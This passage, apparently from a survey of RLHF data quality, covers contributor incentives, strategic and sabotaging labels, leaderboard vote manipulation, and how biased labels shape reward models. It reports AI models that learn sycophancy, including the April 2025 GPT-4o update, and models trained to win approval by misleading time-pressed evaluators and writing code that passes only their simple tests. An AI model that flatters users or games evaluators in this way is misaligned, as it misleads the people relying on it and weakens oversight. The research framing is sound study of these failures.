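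Confirmation works less well when experts share a mistake. Another HLE question asked how soon a pharmacist must use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer in the key was one hour. FutureHouse concluded that this rule applied to vials and that the pharmacist should use an ampoule immediately. It also found a presentation slide that could have misled both people and AI search tools. If a fifth of the wrong keys came from mistakes other experts would also make, about 6 per cent of the accepted questions would have wrong keys. If an expert hands the question to a chatbot, the chatbot will probably give the same wrong answer as the models in the filter, so the developer will throw away a good question.

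To save money, a developer could look at how the models failed before paying anyone to check the questions. If five models give five different answers, the question may simply be hard, but if all five confidently give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key should be checked. Zhai and colleagues used extreme disagreement between models and the key as one sign of a faulty question. After they corrected the faulty questions, the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy much better, which suggests that many of the confident answers marked wrong had been right. Agreement between models doesn't prove that the key is wrong, though, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

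Even a perfectly accurate set of questions that models fail would be an unrepresentative sample of what people ask. Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest that a developer buying training data should also pay for a random sample of the same writers' questions, including those the models answered correctly.

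## Contributors who want to steer the model

Some contributors care how the model turns out. Those described so far want money, a pass, a good reputation or a prize, and mostly don't mind what the developer does with their answers. But a campaigner may want the model to favour one side in arguments about immigration, a solicitor may want it to tell people to see a solicitor, and a worker who objects to the project may want it to fail.

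Unlike people who click through tasks to save time, people who misreport to steer the model would have no reason to keep doing so if the developer announced that it would delete the data but still pay for it. They may also work hard and answer every gold question correctly.

Contributors are steering when they submit answers they don't believe in because they want to affect the model. A campaigner with strong views who really thinks the slanted answer is better is reporting their real judgment, not steering. A developer who dislikes the result in that case should recruit a wider range of people.

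### Evidence that people try

The contractor who told Cox about answering at random or picking the worst answer picked the worst answers as sabotage, so one person can both save effort and try to steer the model. They had felt guilty about this kind of work when they started, but they doubted that their choices made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

That is one anonymous account, but experiments show that ordinary people change their behaviour to influence an AI. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people respond to such proposals and told some of them that their responses would train an AI. Across five studies, people changed how they played to teach the AI what they wanted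 it to do. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, by Treiman, Ho and Kool, describes an earlier experiment in which people gave up money to teach an AI fairness. Their motives were good, but a model trained on their choices would overestimate how often people turn down an unfair offer. They gave up only a few dollars, though, and a contractor who risks losing a job may be less willing to make a sacrifice.

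### Why averaging invites exaggeration

Three contributors are deciding how cautious a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ideal settings are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If they answer honestly and the developer takes the mean, the setting is 0.53. If the third person reports 1.0 instead, the setting rises to 0.57, closer to their ideal. The first person has the same reason to report 0. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) describes a similar case, in which users rate a chatbot's answers 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating toward the score they have in mind.

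If the developer takes the median, the setting is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 when the third person reports 1.0. That person could move it only by reporting less than 0.5, which would move it away from their ideal, so they gain nothing by lying. But the median has the drawback of ignoring how far apart people are, so it would still be 0.5 if the third person's ideal were 0.51.

A preference comparison leaves less room for exaggeration, because a contributor can only choose A or B. But someone who prefers the more cautious answer in 70 per cent of pairs can still exaggerate by choosing it in all of them.

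They can also vote against a strong rival. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that standard training on pooled comparisons implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting method that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks another answer below it. Suppose two contributors rank three answers A, B, C, and three others rank them B, A, C. B wins by 8 points to 7. If A's two supporters insincerely rank C above B, B falls to 6 points and A wins. If B's supporters then rank C above A, B wins again, but C comes second.

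### What one strategic contributor can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues study two existing training methods for people who disagree, in a setting where each contributor cares about different features of an answer. Pessimistic Social Welfare is designed to maximize total satisfaction, using cautious estimates where data are thin. MaxMin-RLHF is designed to make the least satisfied contributor as satisfied as possible. Neither is strategyproof, meaning that a contributor can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

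Their example for the first method has two contributors. One could be an editor who values only brevity, and the other a counsellor who values only warmth. Answer A is somewhat brief and somewhat warm, while answer B is briefer but cold.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the editor | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Value to the counsellor | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Total if the editor pretends to dislike warmth | 0.50 | 0.75 |

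The editor gets answer B by claiming to dislike something they don't care about. The same lie can defeat MaxMin-RLHF, because it makes the editor look like the person answer A would leave worst off.

In the worst case, a single strategic contributor can make the result of Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose ten people each value accuracy at 1 on a scale that goes up to 10. An eleventh wants the model to mention their employer's product, which only one answer does. That answer is useless but has a lot of decorative formatting. Nobody cares about the formatting, but the eleventh person claims to value it at 10, which matches the other ten combined. A very small difference between the answers can then be enough for the useless one to be chosen.

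The attack in this example works only if honest people have mild preferences and the method lets one person claim a very strong one. A developer could prevent this particular attack by giving everyone's preferences the same total strength, but the method would then ignore real differences in how much people care.

### The cost of removing the incentive

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that in elections with at least three possible winners and no element of chance, the only strategyproof rule is to let one fixed voter decide. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this result, and a version of it that allows for chance, to show that any strategyproof training method can perform *k* times worse than the best model, where *k* is the number of contributors. For instance, ten people might each have a different favourite answer but like the same compromise almost as much. The compromise would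 give a total satisfaction of nearly 10, while letting one person decide would give about 1.

This is a worst case, so they add some assumptions and propose a method that does better, Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of values that makes a person's recorded choices most probable.) The method uses only each contributor's own comparisons to estimate how much that person values each feature, then takes the median for each feature across contributors. Because the estimates are uncertain, it considers every set of medians that the data reasonably allow and picks the model that performs best under the least favourable set.

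The guarantees require a person's satisfaction to be a weighted sum of known features. They also require a model that can change each feature without affecting the others, which seems unrealistic for text because warmer answers are often longer. Finally, each contributor must compare enough varied answers to cover everything the model might do, including things that only a dishonest contributor would ask for.

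Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most a contributor can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each person makes. If everyone is honest, the model falls short of the best one by at most an amount that grows with

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding contributors shrinks the first term but increases the second. Quadrupling their number halves the first term, but each person would have to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing, which means 64 times as many labels in all. These are upper limits, and the actual loss could be much smaller.

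The first term also relies on the median approaching the mean in a large group, which happens only if opinions are spread fairly evenly around the mean. If 60 per cent of people value emoji at +1 and 40 per cent at −5, the mean is −1.4 but the median is +1, no matter how many people the developer hires.

### Learning whom to trust

Hao and Duan take a different approach, in which contributors work in repeated rounds and earn influence by being right. Each contributor reports the probability that customers will prefer one answer to another. The developer combines the reports, releases the updated model and finds out what customers actually preferred. It then multiplies each contributor's weight by

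1 − α × (average squared error)

where α controls how quickly weights change. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they say so, and 0.30 if they exaggerate to 1.0. With five contributors and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. After those 100 rounds, a contributor who always reported 0.7 would have about three times the weight of one who always exaggerated.

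Hao and Duan prove that the combined judgment's average shortfall from the best contributor shrinks toward zero over time. Under simple averaging it doesn't, because the best contributor never gets more weight than the rest. The median doesn't lead contributors to report truthfully in their model either, because each contributor wants their own report to be the one the developer uses, whatever its value, so they all converge on the same number. In the earlier example, people instead cared about where the setting ended up.

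The weighting scheme is vulnerable to contributors who want to steer the model. A campaigner could answer honestly about cooking and spreadsheets for months, then use the accumulated weight to influence what the model says about immigration. The scheme also needs customers to reveal the right answer in every round. Customers may do so for a summary of a document, but they disagree about immigration as much as the contributors do. Hao and Duan tested the scheme only in simulations with randomly generated preferences.

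### Letting contributors choose only a side

More recent work reaches a more favourable conclusion about ordinary training. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider contributors who always pick the answer they prefer and so cannot exaggerate. If the training questions resemble those the model will face, and preferences are again weighted sums of features, pooled training has the same overall effect on people as picking a contributor at random for each question and following their choice. That method is strategyproof. The editor chooses B and the counsellor chooses A, so the model gives each answer half the time, and neither contributor can do better by lying.

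Total satisfaction is then 0.875, compared with 1 if the model always gave answer A. In theory the loss can be unlimited, for instance when a small group cares intensely and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss in four sets of real choices, which were about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

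The result depends on the model continuing to give each answer in proportion to its support. Developers usually train a model to favour whichever answer scores highest, which would probably bring back the incentive to vote against a strong rival.

A strategyproof method also doesn't stop whoever assigns the work from steering the model. If Alice tends to find health advice unsafe and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe, a manager who wants a more cautious model can give the health items to Alice and the political ones to Bob. Liu, Guo and Conitzer simulated this in *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026), using recorded safety judgments from 104 people, each of whom judged three chatbot replies. They kept everyone's workload and each reply's gender mix the same, and used past judgments to decide who judged what. The trained model then flagged a larger share of new replies as unsafe than it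 did when assignments ignored past judgments. The increase was 63 percentage points in one split of the data, but only 5 in another. In a similar test with ratings of road hazards, fixing some assignments in advance by a neutral rule reduced the manager's influence.

### Whether one label is worth a lie

A contributor who wants to help answer A by voting against answer B needs to know that B is A's main rival and how the developer will combine the votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic agents "once they understand the aggregation rule". Most contractors don't even know who the client is, so strategies this elaborate are probably rare in paid work.

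Sabotage takes much less knowledge, but its effect depends on how many other people are rating. Suppose honest contributors pick the better answer 80 per cent of the time. If one person in a group of 300 always picks the worse one, the share of correct choices falls to 79.7 per cent, which supports the doubts of the contractor who spoke to Cox. If only five specialists cover a topic, one saboteur lowers the share from 80 to 64 per cent. Experts therefore have more power than general raters to steer a model, and can more easily see that they have it.

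Feeling unimportant can also change how people behave. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), students made 30 choices about dividing money with a partner. An algorithm trained on those choices then made another, for real money. Students who supplied only 1 or 50 per cent of its training data chose more selfishly than those who supplied all of it.

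Money doesn't seem to explain the difference, because students who supplied all the data for an algorithm that would decide for strangers were about as generous as those whose own pay depended on it. There were only about 30 decision-makers in each group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A large pool of contributors dilutes sabotage, but this result suggests that it may also make well-meaning people less careful about the example they set.

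### Attempts to sway real systems

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it learned from racist messages on Twitter and began producing inflammatory ones. Most measurements of the problem come from simulated attacks on public leaderboards, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and their votes determine a ranking. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that if 10 per cent of votes came from careless or hostile visitors, a model could move by up to five places. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) added strategic votes to more than 100,000 real ones. Adding under 2 per cent raised some models two or three places, and adding about 10 per cent raised some by as many as 20.

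These simulations show how much a campaign could achieve, not whether anyone has run one. AI companies have a clear motive to run one, because a high rank attracts customers and investors. Leaderboards are also easier to attack than a paid project, where contributors must pass an assessment and can lose their income.

Meta gathered direct evidence about hostile users when it put a chatbot online to learn from the public. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that crowd workers agreed with 70 per cent of users' likes and 79 per cent of their dislikes. The disagreements weren't necessarily malicious, especially since a message counted as disliked if even one of three crowd workers disliked it. But people who wrote one unsafe message were more likely than others to write another, which suggests a distinct group of trolls.

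A later analysis, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), found that 29 per cent of users' messages came from conversations classed as adversarial. Crowd workers judged 47 per cent of the messages in those conversations to be good, compared with 75 per cent in ordinary ones. Many users in the adversarial conversations were presumably provoking the chatbot for fun and had no plan to retrain it.

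Consistent trolls may be fairly easy to correct for, since someone who reverses every label provides as much information as an honest rater once the developer knows to flip the answers. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) had several users rate each message and used a statistical model to infer the correct labels. The model was highly accurate when the trolls were consistent, even when they were the majority. The contractor who alternated between random answers and the worst ones would be harder to correct for.

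No developer appears to have published similar figures for paid contributors, and a careful campaigner would be hard to detect. Someone who judges 500 pairs and misreports only on the ten about immigration would change their rate of agreement with colleagues by at most two percentage points, about as much as it would vary by chance.

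## How distorted labels change the trained model

Training treats a label that a campaigner falsified the same way as one that a tired pharmacist guessed. Collecting more labels can largely overcome random errors, but not a shortcut that many contributors share. The reward model learns that shortcut, and training against the reward model can turn a slight bias in the labels into a consistent pattern in the trained model's behavior.

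### From label to score

Suppose careful contributors prefer answer A to answer B 80 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives A a lead of 1.39 points. If contributors judge 70 per cent of items carefully and flip a coin on the rest, A's recorded share is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71 per cent. A still leads, but by only 0.90 points.

In a closer pair, where A is the shorter answer, careful contributors would choose A 60 per cent of the time. If contributors pick the longer answer on the 30 per cent of items they don't judge properly, A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, and its lead of 0.41 points becomes a deficit of 0.32. With the same shortcut, A would still have won the first pair with 56 per cent. At this level of effort, the longer answer wins unless at least 71 per cent of careful contributors would favour the shorter one.

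The table shows how likely it is that most labels on the closer pair will favour A, the better answer.

| Labels collected | Coin flips on 30% of items | Longer answer on 30% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76% | 21% |
| 101 | 92% | 5% |
| 401 | 99.8% | Under 0.1% |

Developers rarely buy 401 labels for one pair. They usually collect one or a few labels on each of many thousands of pairs, but the same logic applies. Random choices about a legal memo and a recipe are unrelated, so they tend to cancel out when the reward model learns general rules. When raters choose the longer answer, however, their choices share a feature that the model can easily detect. With more pairs, it estimates the value of length more precisely.

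More data may not correct random error either if the error is concentrated in certain items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. If contributors read only the easy medical questions and flipped a coin on every difficult one, even a million labels would contain no information about the difficult ones.

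### From score to behaviour

When the developer trains the main model against these scores, it limits how far the model can move from where it started. In an idealised version of this training,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

where β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, and the reward model gives long ones the 0.32-point advantage from the example above. With β at 1, the trained model writes long answers 58 per cent of the time, exactly as often as contributors chose them. With β at 5 it does so 83 per cent of the time, and with β at 10, 96 per cent. Coin-flipping has the opposite effect. It shrinks A's lead, so the same β moves the model less, and the developer can make up for that in the 80 per cent example by raising β by about half.

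Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training against a reward model. They show that gentle optimisation makes a model more sycophantic if replies that agree with the false belief score higher on average than replies that correct it. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so a shortage of labels can't be the cause of the increase.

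Agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still score lower than replies that correct the user. Suppose they win nine pairs out of ten by 55 to 45 and lose the tenth by 95 to 5. When the reward model averages the leads, the heavy loss outweighs the narrow wins, so the model scores correction higher. A few comparisons in which contributors firmly reject flattery can therefore offset many in which they slightly prefer it.

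Shapira and colleagues then tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user leaned toward a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average. They also generated several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of replies, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

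The researchers did not vary anyone's incentives. They suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. A rater who shares the mistake is reporting their real judgment, so better incentives would change the label only if they led the rater to check the facts.

Strong optimisation can exploit random error too. If a developer generates thousands of answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer probably owes some of its score to luck. Past a certain point, further optimisation can lower true quality even as the score keeps rising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in line with

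√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the trained model may move from the starting one. They used a large reward model in place of human contributors and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. The pattern persisted when random noise flipped 33.6 per cent of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser.

The formula implies that a developer with more comparisons can safely optimise harder, but that the returns diminish quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to about 10,000 gives half the improvement of increasing it from 600 to 300,000. The simulated noise did not favour any particular style, so the experiment doesn't suggest that more data would help when raters use a shortcut that does favour one.

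### How much random noise a model can tolerate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the damage from random error. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, then corrupted between 5 and 50 per cent of the labels. They trained a small language model on these labels to summarise Reddit posts and hold conversations, and measured how often its answers beat those it had written before this training.

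Below 30 per cent noise, adding another 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45 per cent noise, training improved the model. If the noise came from contributors flipping a coin on items they hadn't read, 45 per cent would mean that they read only one item in ten.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reward models. When a quarter of the labels were random, a reward model chose the better answer in 80 per cent of cases on a standard test. Its accuracy was still 72 per cent when three-quarters were random, but fell to 53 per cent, close to chance, when all of them were.

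These results are reassuring about contributors who click at random. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise and found that all three did about equal harm at the same noise rate, but none of them favoured responses with a recognisable feature such as length. Neither study had people produce the noisy labels, so neither could vary a contributor's incentives.

### The summarisers that learned to copy

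An early OpenAI experiment showed what can happen when contributors use a shortcut. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers at Scale AI picked the best of four summaries, and each main model learned from 60,000 of these labels.

The models mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news. Labellers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96 per cent of comparisons for Reddit and 84 per cent for news. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the models' summaries in 55 per cent of comparisons for Reddit and 60 per cent for news.

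Copying did have an advantage in accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, and found that 26 and 29 of them, respectively, were accurate. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. But accuracy alone doesn't easily explain why they so often preferred copied sentences to a person's summary. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some labellers checked mainly for copying because they could do it quickly.

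That would save effort, which piece-rate pay encourages, but the experiment didn't vary pay or deadlines, so the motive is an inference. More labels didn't clearly help either. Labellers preferred the news model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000, but their preference was reversed for the Reddit models.

The design also made the problem hard to catch, because labellers judged the model's latest summaries while it was still training. Ziegler and colleagues often noticed a drop in label quality only after a training run had finished. OpenAI managed its labellers differently in a later summarisation project.

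### Persuading evaluators who are short of time

Training might also make a model's mistakes harder to notice, which is a greater worry than copied sentences because those are easy to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word) and argued for its answer. An evaluator had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program and the evaluator had ten minutes to test it.

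Wen and colleagues compared how 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged the model before and after it was trained to maximize a reward. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The last two columns show how often evaluators approved wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
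|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved on either task. The evaluators had a financial reason to be careful, since they earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. They also spent at least as long on the trained model's answers as on the earlier ones. But few people can read a passage of that length properly in three minutes, so they had to rely partly on how convincing the argument sounded. Everyone doing a given task had the same bonus scheme and time limit, so the experiment can't show how either affected the results.

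The reading results have a serious problem, however. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The main model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

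They repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the sign that the model was exploiting the reward disappeared. It was also absent when they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, so the missing text wasn't the only reason for the difference. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. They still think that optimising for approval can reward a model for misleading people, but that the published effects are probably much too large.

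The programming result is closer to the shortcut described above. In a pilot, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, it wrote some faulty programs that passed every test an evaluator devised. One passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests, while the model's attempt before training had passed 58 per cent but failed the evaluator's first test. Models that Wen and colleagues trained to be correct instead misled people far less often when they were wrong. But Chandna and colleagues found that the study's code cut off about a third of the programming prompts too, and that it limited the length of the model's programs. That limit may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to check.

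### Length, jargon and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar shortcuts in reward models. It examined 2,500 comparisons from a public dataset and four reward models trained on that dataset. When only one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature. On the jargon pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges more than half the time.

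A slight bias can have a large effect because a reward model that gives jargon even a small bonus will favour it every time two answers are otherwise equal. For formatting, people chose the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5 per cent of the time and the reward models 89.5 per cent, but these figures are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of answers. On the rewritten pairs, the human judges also tended to like structure. The study traces the bias to the training data but did not vary the incentives of the people who labelled it.

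Flattery also varies a good deal from test to test. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model switched from a right answer to a wrong one that the user had suggested. One model switched on 12 per cent of the questions it had got right in a general-knowledge test and 51 per cent in a mathematics test. This, too, is a measurement of the reward model and does not show why its contributors chose as they did.

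A developer who notices one of these leanings can subtract it from the score, but the model may then exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy occurred when they trained it without the penalty. They changed the reward and not the human labels, so the study tests the effect of the correction, not of contributors' motives. It suggests that developers who correct for length should check what else has changed.

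### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

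Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores one point below an honest answer on the main signal and two points above it on user feedback. If the main signal has a weight of 80 per cent and user feedback 20 per cent, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the weight of user feedback rises to 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, so the model learns to flatter even though the users and both signals haven't changed.

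OpenAI had evidence of the problem before the release, because some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations looked good, none of them tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. That approval couldn't show whether the testers were right, because the model had learned partly from the same kind of approval.

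Nobody paid these users or threatened to reject their ratings. OpenAI inferred from the outcome that their feedback had favoured agreeable answers, but it did not report an experiment on why they rated as they did. Some may have been reporting exactly how they felt. A person who has just quarrelled with a colleague might sincerely like an answer that takes their side, then think less of it a week later.

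### What experiments on contributors have varied

The evidence that incentives change labels and the evidence that labels change models come mostly from separate studies. Liu and colleagues varied bonuses in their work on golden questions but measured only label accuracy. Kaushik and colleagues came closer to linking the two in their experiment with adversarial questions, because they trained models on the resulting data, but they changed the workers' task and pay at the same time.

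*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested how a reward model changed when the same annotators labelled similar sets of data with different amounts of guidance. Their labels improved the model's score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and two answers, and by 1.1 points when they also received guidelines and a description of what a good answer to that prompt needed.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught some people to judge behaviour by how far it fell short of the best possible course. A system that learned from their choices reached near-optimal performance more often than one that learned from people without this training. Teaching others to judge behaviour by the total reward earned along the way worked comparatively poorly. Both experiments show that how people judge can affect the trained model. Incentives presumably affect it too, by changing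 how people judge, though neither experiment varied pay.

### What a model copies from a demonstration

A model trained on demonstrations learns from all of their text and only their text. When the paediatrician adds a list of rare causes to satisfy a reviewer, training makes such lists more probable. A lawyer who cites a case without opening it may produce the same text as one who has read it, and training on that text has the same effect either way. The model learns to add a citation to such claims, whether or not it can check the case.

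Ziegler and colleagues saw something similar in a model that imitated human summaries. It paraphrased, as people do, but often swapped names or combined sentences incorrectly. Only 8 of 30 Reddit summaries and 19 of 30 news summaries were accurate. Before any reward training, Wen and colleagues' reading model had learned to imitate people's arguments and already tended to invent evidence, although the people who wrote those arguments had the story in front of them. Both models had learned the form of careful work without the checking, but they were small, and a stronger model would make fewer such mistakes. Neither experiment varied what the demonstrators earned.

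Omitted steps may matter more in the reasoning traces that some experts now write. An expert might try two approaches that fail before finding one that works, then write up only the last because a reviewer will prefer a tidy account. Training on many such traces would give a model few examples of someone noticing a mistake and starting again, and adding more of the same kind wouldn't help. A developer could ask experts to leave their false starts in, but those whose pay depends on a reviewer would have to believe that the reviewer won't mark them down for it.

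Imitation roughly preserves how common a habit is, so if 60 per cent of demonstrations contain an unnecessary list, about 60 per cent of the model's answers will too. Preference training then starts from that rate. With the 0.32-point advantage from earlier and β at 5, it would raise a habit's frequency from 5 to 21 per cent of answers, or from 60 to 88 per cent. If the habit never appeared, the reward model would have no examples of it to score highly.

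## Hidden checks and performance bonuses

Bad labels can be hard to detect from the model trained on them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a tenth of a public dataset's comparisons, and the resulting reward model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. A company that wants to know who is supplying bad labels therefore has to check the contributors' work directly. It can have an expert review some of it, hide gold questions (ones with known answers) among the ordinary ones, or show contributors the same item twice. It can then tie their pay to the results.

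### Having an expert review a sample

In expert review, a manager or senior contributor judges a random sample of a rater's comparisons and counts how often they agree with the rater. The company uses this count to decide whether the rater's effort level is acceptable, say close to 1, or low enough to penalise, say 0.8. It can err by penalising a careful rater or passing a careless one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that after n reviewed items, whatever rule the company uses,

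combined chance of the two mistakes ≥ ½ × exp(−nD)

where D measures how different the careful and careless contributors' choices look on a typical item. Suppose every pair divides careful contributors 95 to 5. Someone with an effort level of 0.8 would pick the popular answer 86 per cent of the time, D is about 0.059, and the company needs at least 28 items to get the combined chance down to 10 per cent. If every pair divides them 70 to 30, the careless contributor picks the popular answer 66 per cent of the time. D is then only 0.0037, and the minimum rises to about 430.

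Many real comparisons are close. Liu, Wang and colleagues applied their bound to four public datasets and found that three would need roughly 100 to 500 reviewed items per contributor. The fourth would need far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. These figures are approximate, since they estimated how clear each pair was using reward models and scores from people or GPT-4. But the bound also favors the reviewer by assuming they know exactly how careful people would divide on each pair.

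A real reviewer has only their own opinion to go on, so the chance that they agree with a contributor is (1 + cη)/2, where η is the contributor's effort level and c measures how strongly the reviewer's opinions correlate with a careful contributor's. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts labelled 5,651 comparisons, with three experts judging each one. Any two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and they agreed more about law and science than about art and daily life. If they were all paying full attention, c is about 0.43, and a contributor with an effort level of 0.8 would agree with a reviewer 67 per cent of the time. Telling 67 from 71 per cent, with a combined error of 10 per cent, takes about 1,250 reviewed items.

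Liu, Wang and colleagues imagine a contributor who labels 1,000 items a week. For a weekly review, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them, so the company might as well pay the expert to do the labelling, though it would then need a way to assess the expert.

### Hiding questions with known answers

Gold questions are clear-cut enough that any careful person would answer them the same way. A contributor with effort η gets each one right with probability (1 + η)/2, which is 100 per cent at full effort (η = 1) and 90 per cent at η = 0.8. Someone at 0.8 would still answer all of ten gold questions correctly 35 per cent of the time, but all of 30 only 4 per cent of the time.

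Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that gold questions should have clear answers and should resemble the ordinary questions closely enough for people to treat both alike. To find them cheaply, the company uses a reward model to estimate which answer people would prefer in each pair, and keeps the pairs where the model is most certain. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90 per cent of the pairs in the most certain tenth. They suggest that experts then filter the list, and recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, cite a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels, which would be about 32 for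 1,000 labels.

It's hard to meet both requirements at once, because clear comparisons tend to be easy. A pharmacist who reads the short, easy pairs and guesses on the long ones could get every gold question right.

### Asking the same question twice

A self-consistency check needs neither an expert nor a known answer. On items that a contributor answers by flipping a coin, the two answers match half the time. On the others, an honest person may still change their mind, and Liu, Wang and colleagues write the probability of this as δ/2. The overall rate of agreement is therefore

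η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = η(1 − δ)/2 + ½

If δ is 0.1, a contributor with full effort gives the same answer to a repeated item 95 per cent of the time, and one with an effort level of 0.8 does 86 per cent of the time. Roughly 110 repeated items are enough to tell the two apart with a combined error of 10 per cent. The check is fair to people with unusual tastes because it compares each contributor only with themselves.

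The formula assumes that someone who attends to an item the first time also attends to it the second time. If attention is independent on the two occasions, η² replaces η in the formula, and the contributor with η = 0.8 would score 79 per cent. A company using the original formula would estimate that contributor's effort at 0.64 rather than 0.8.

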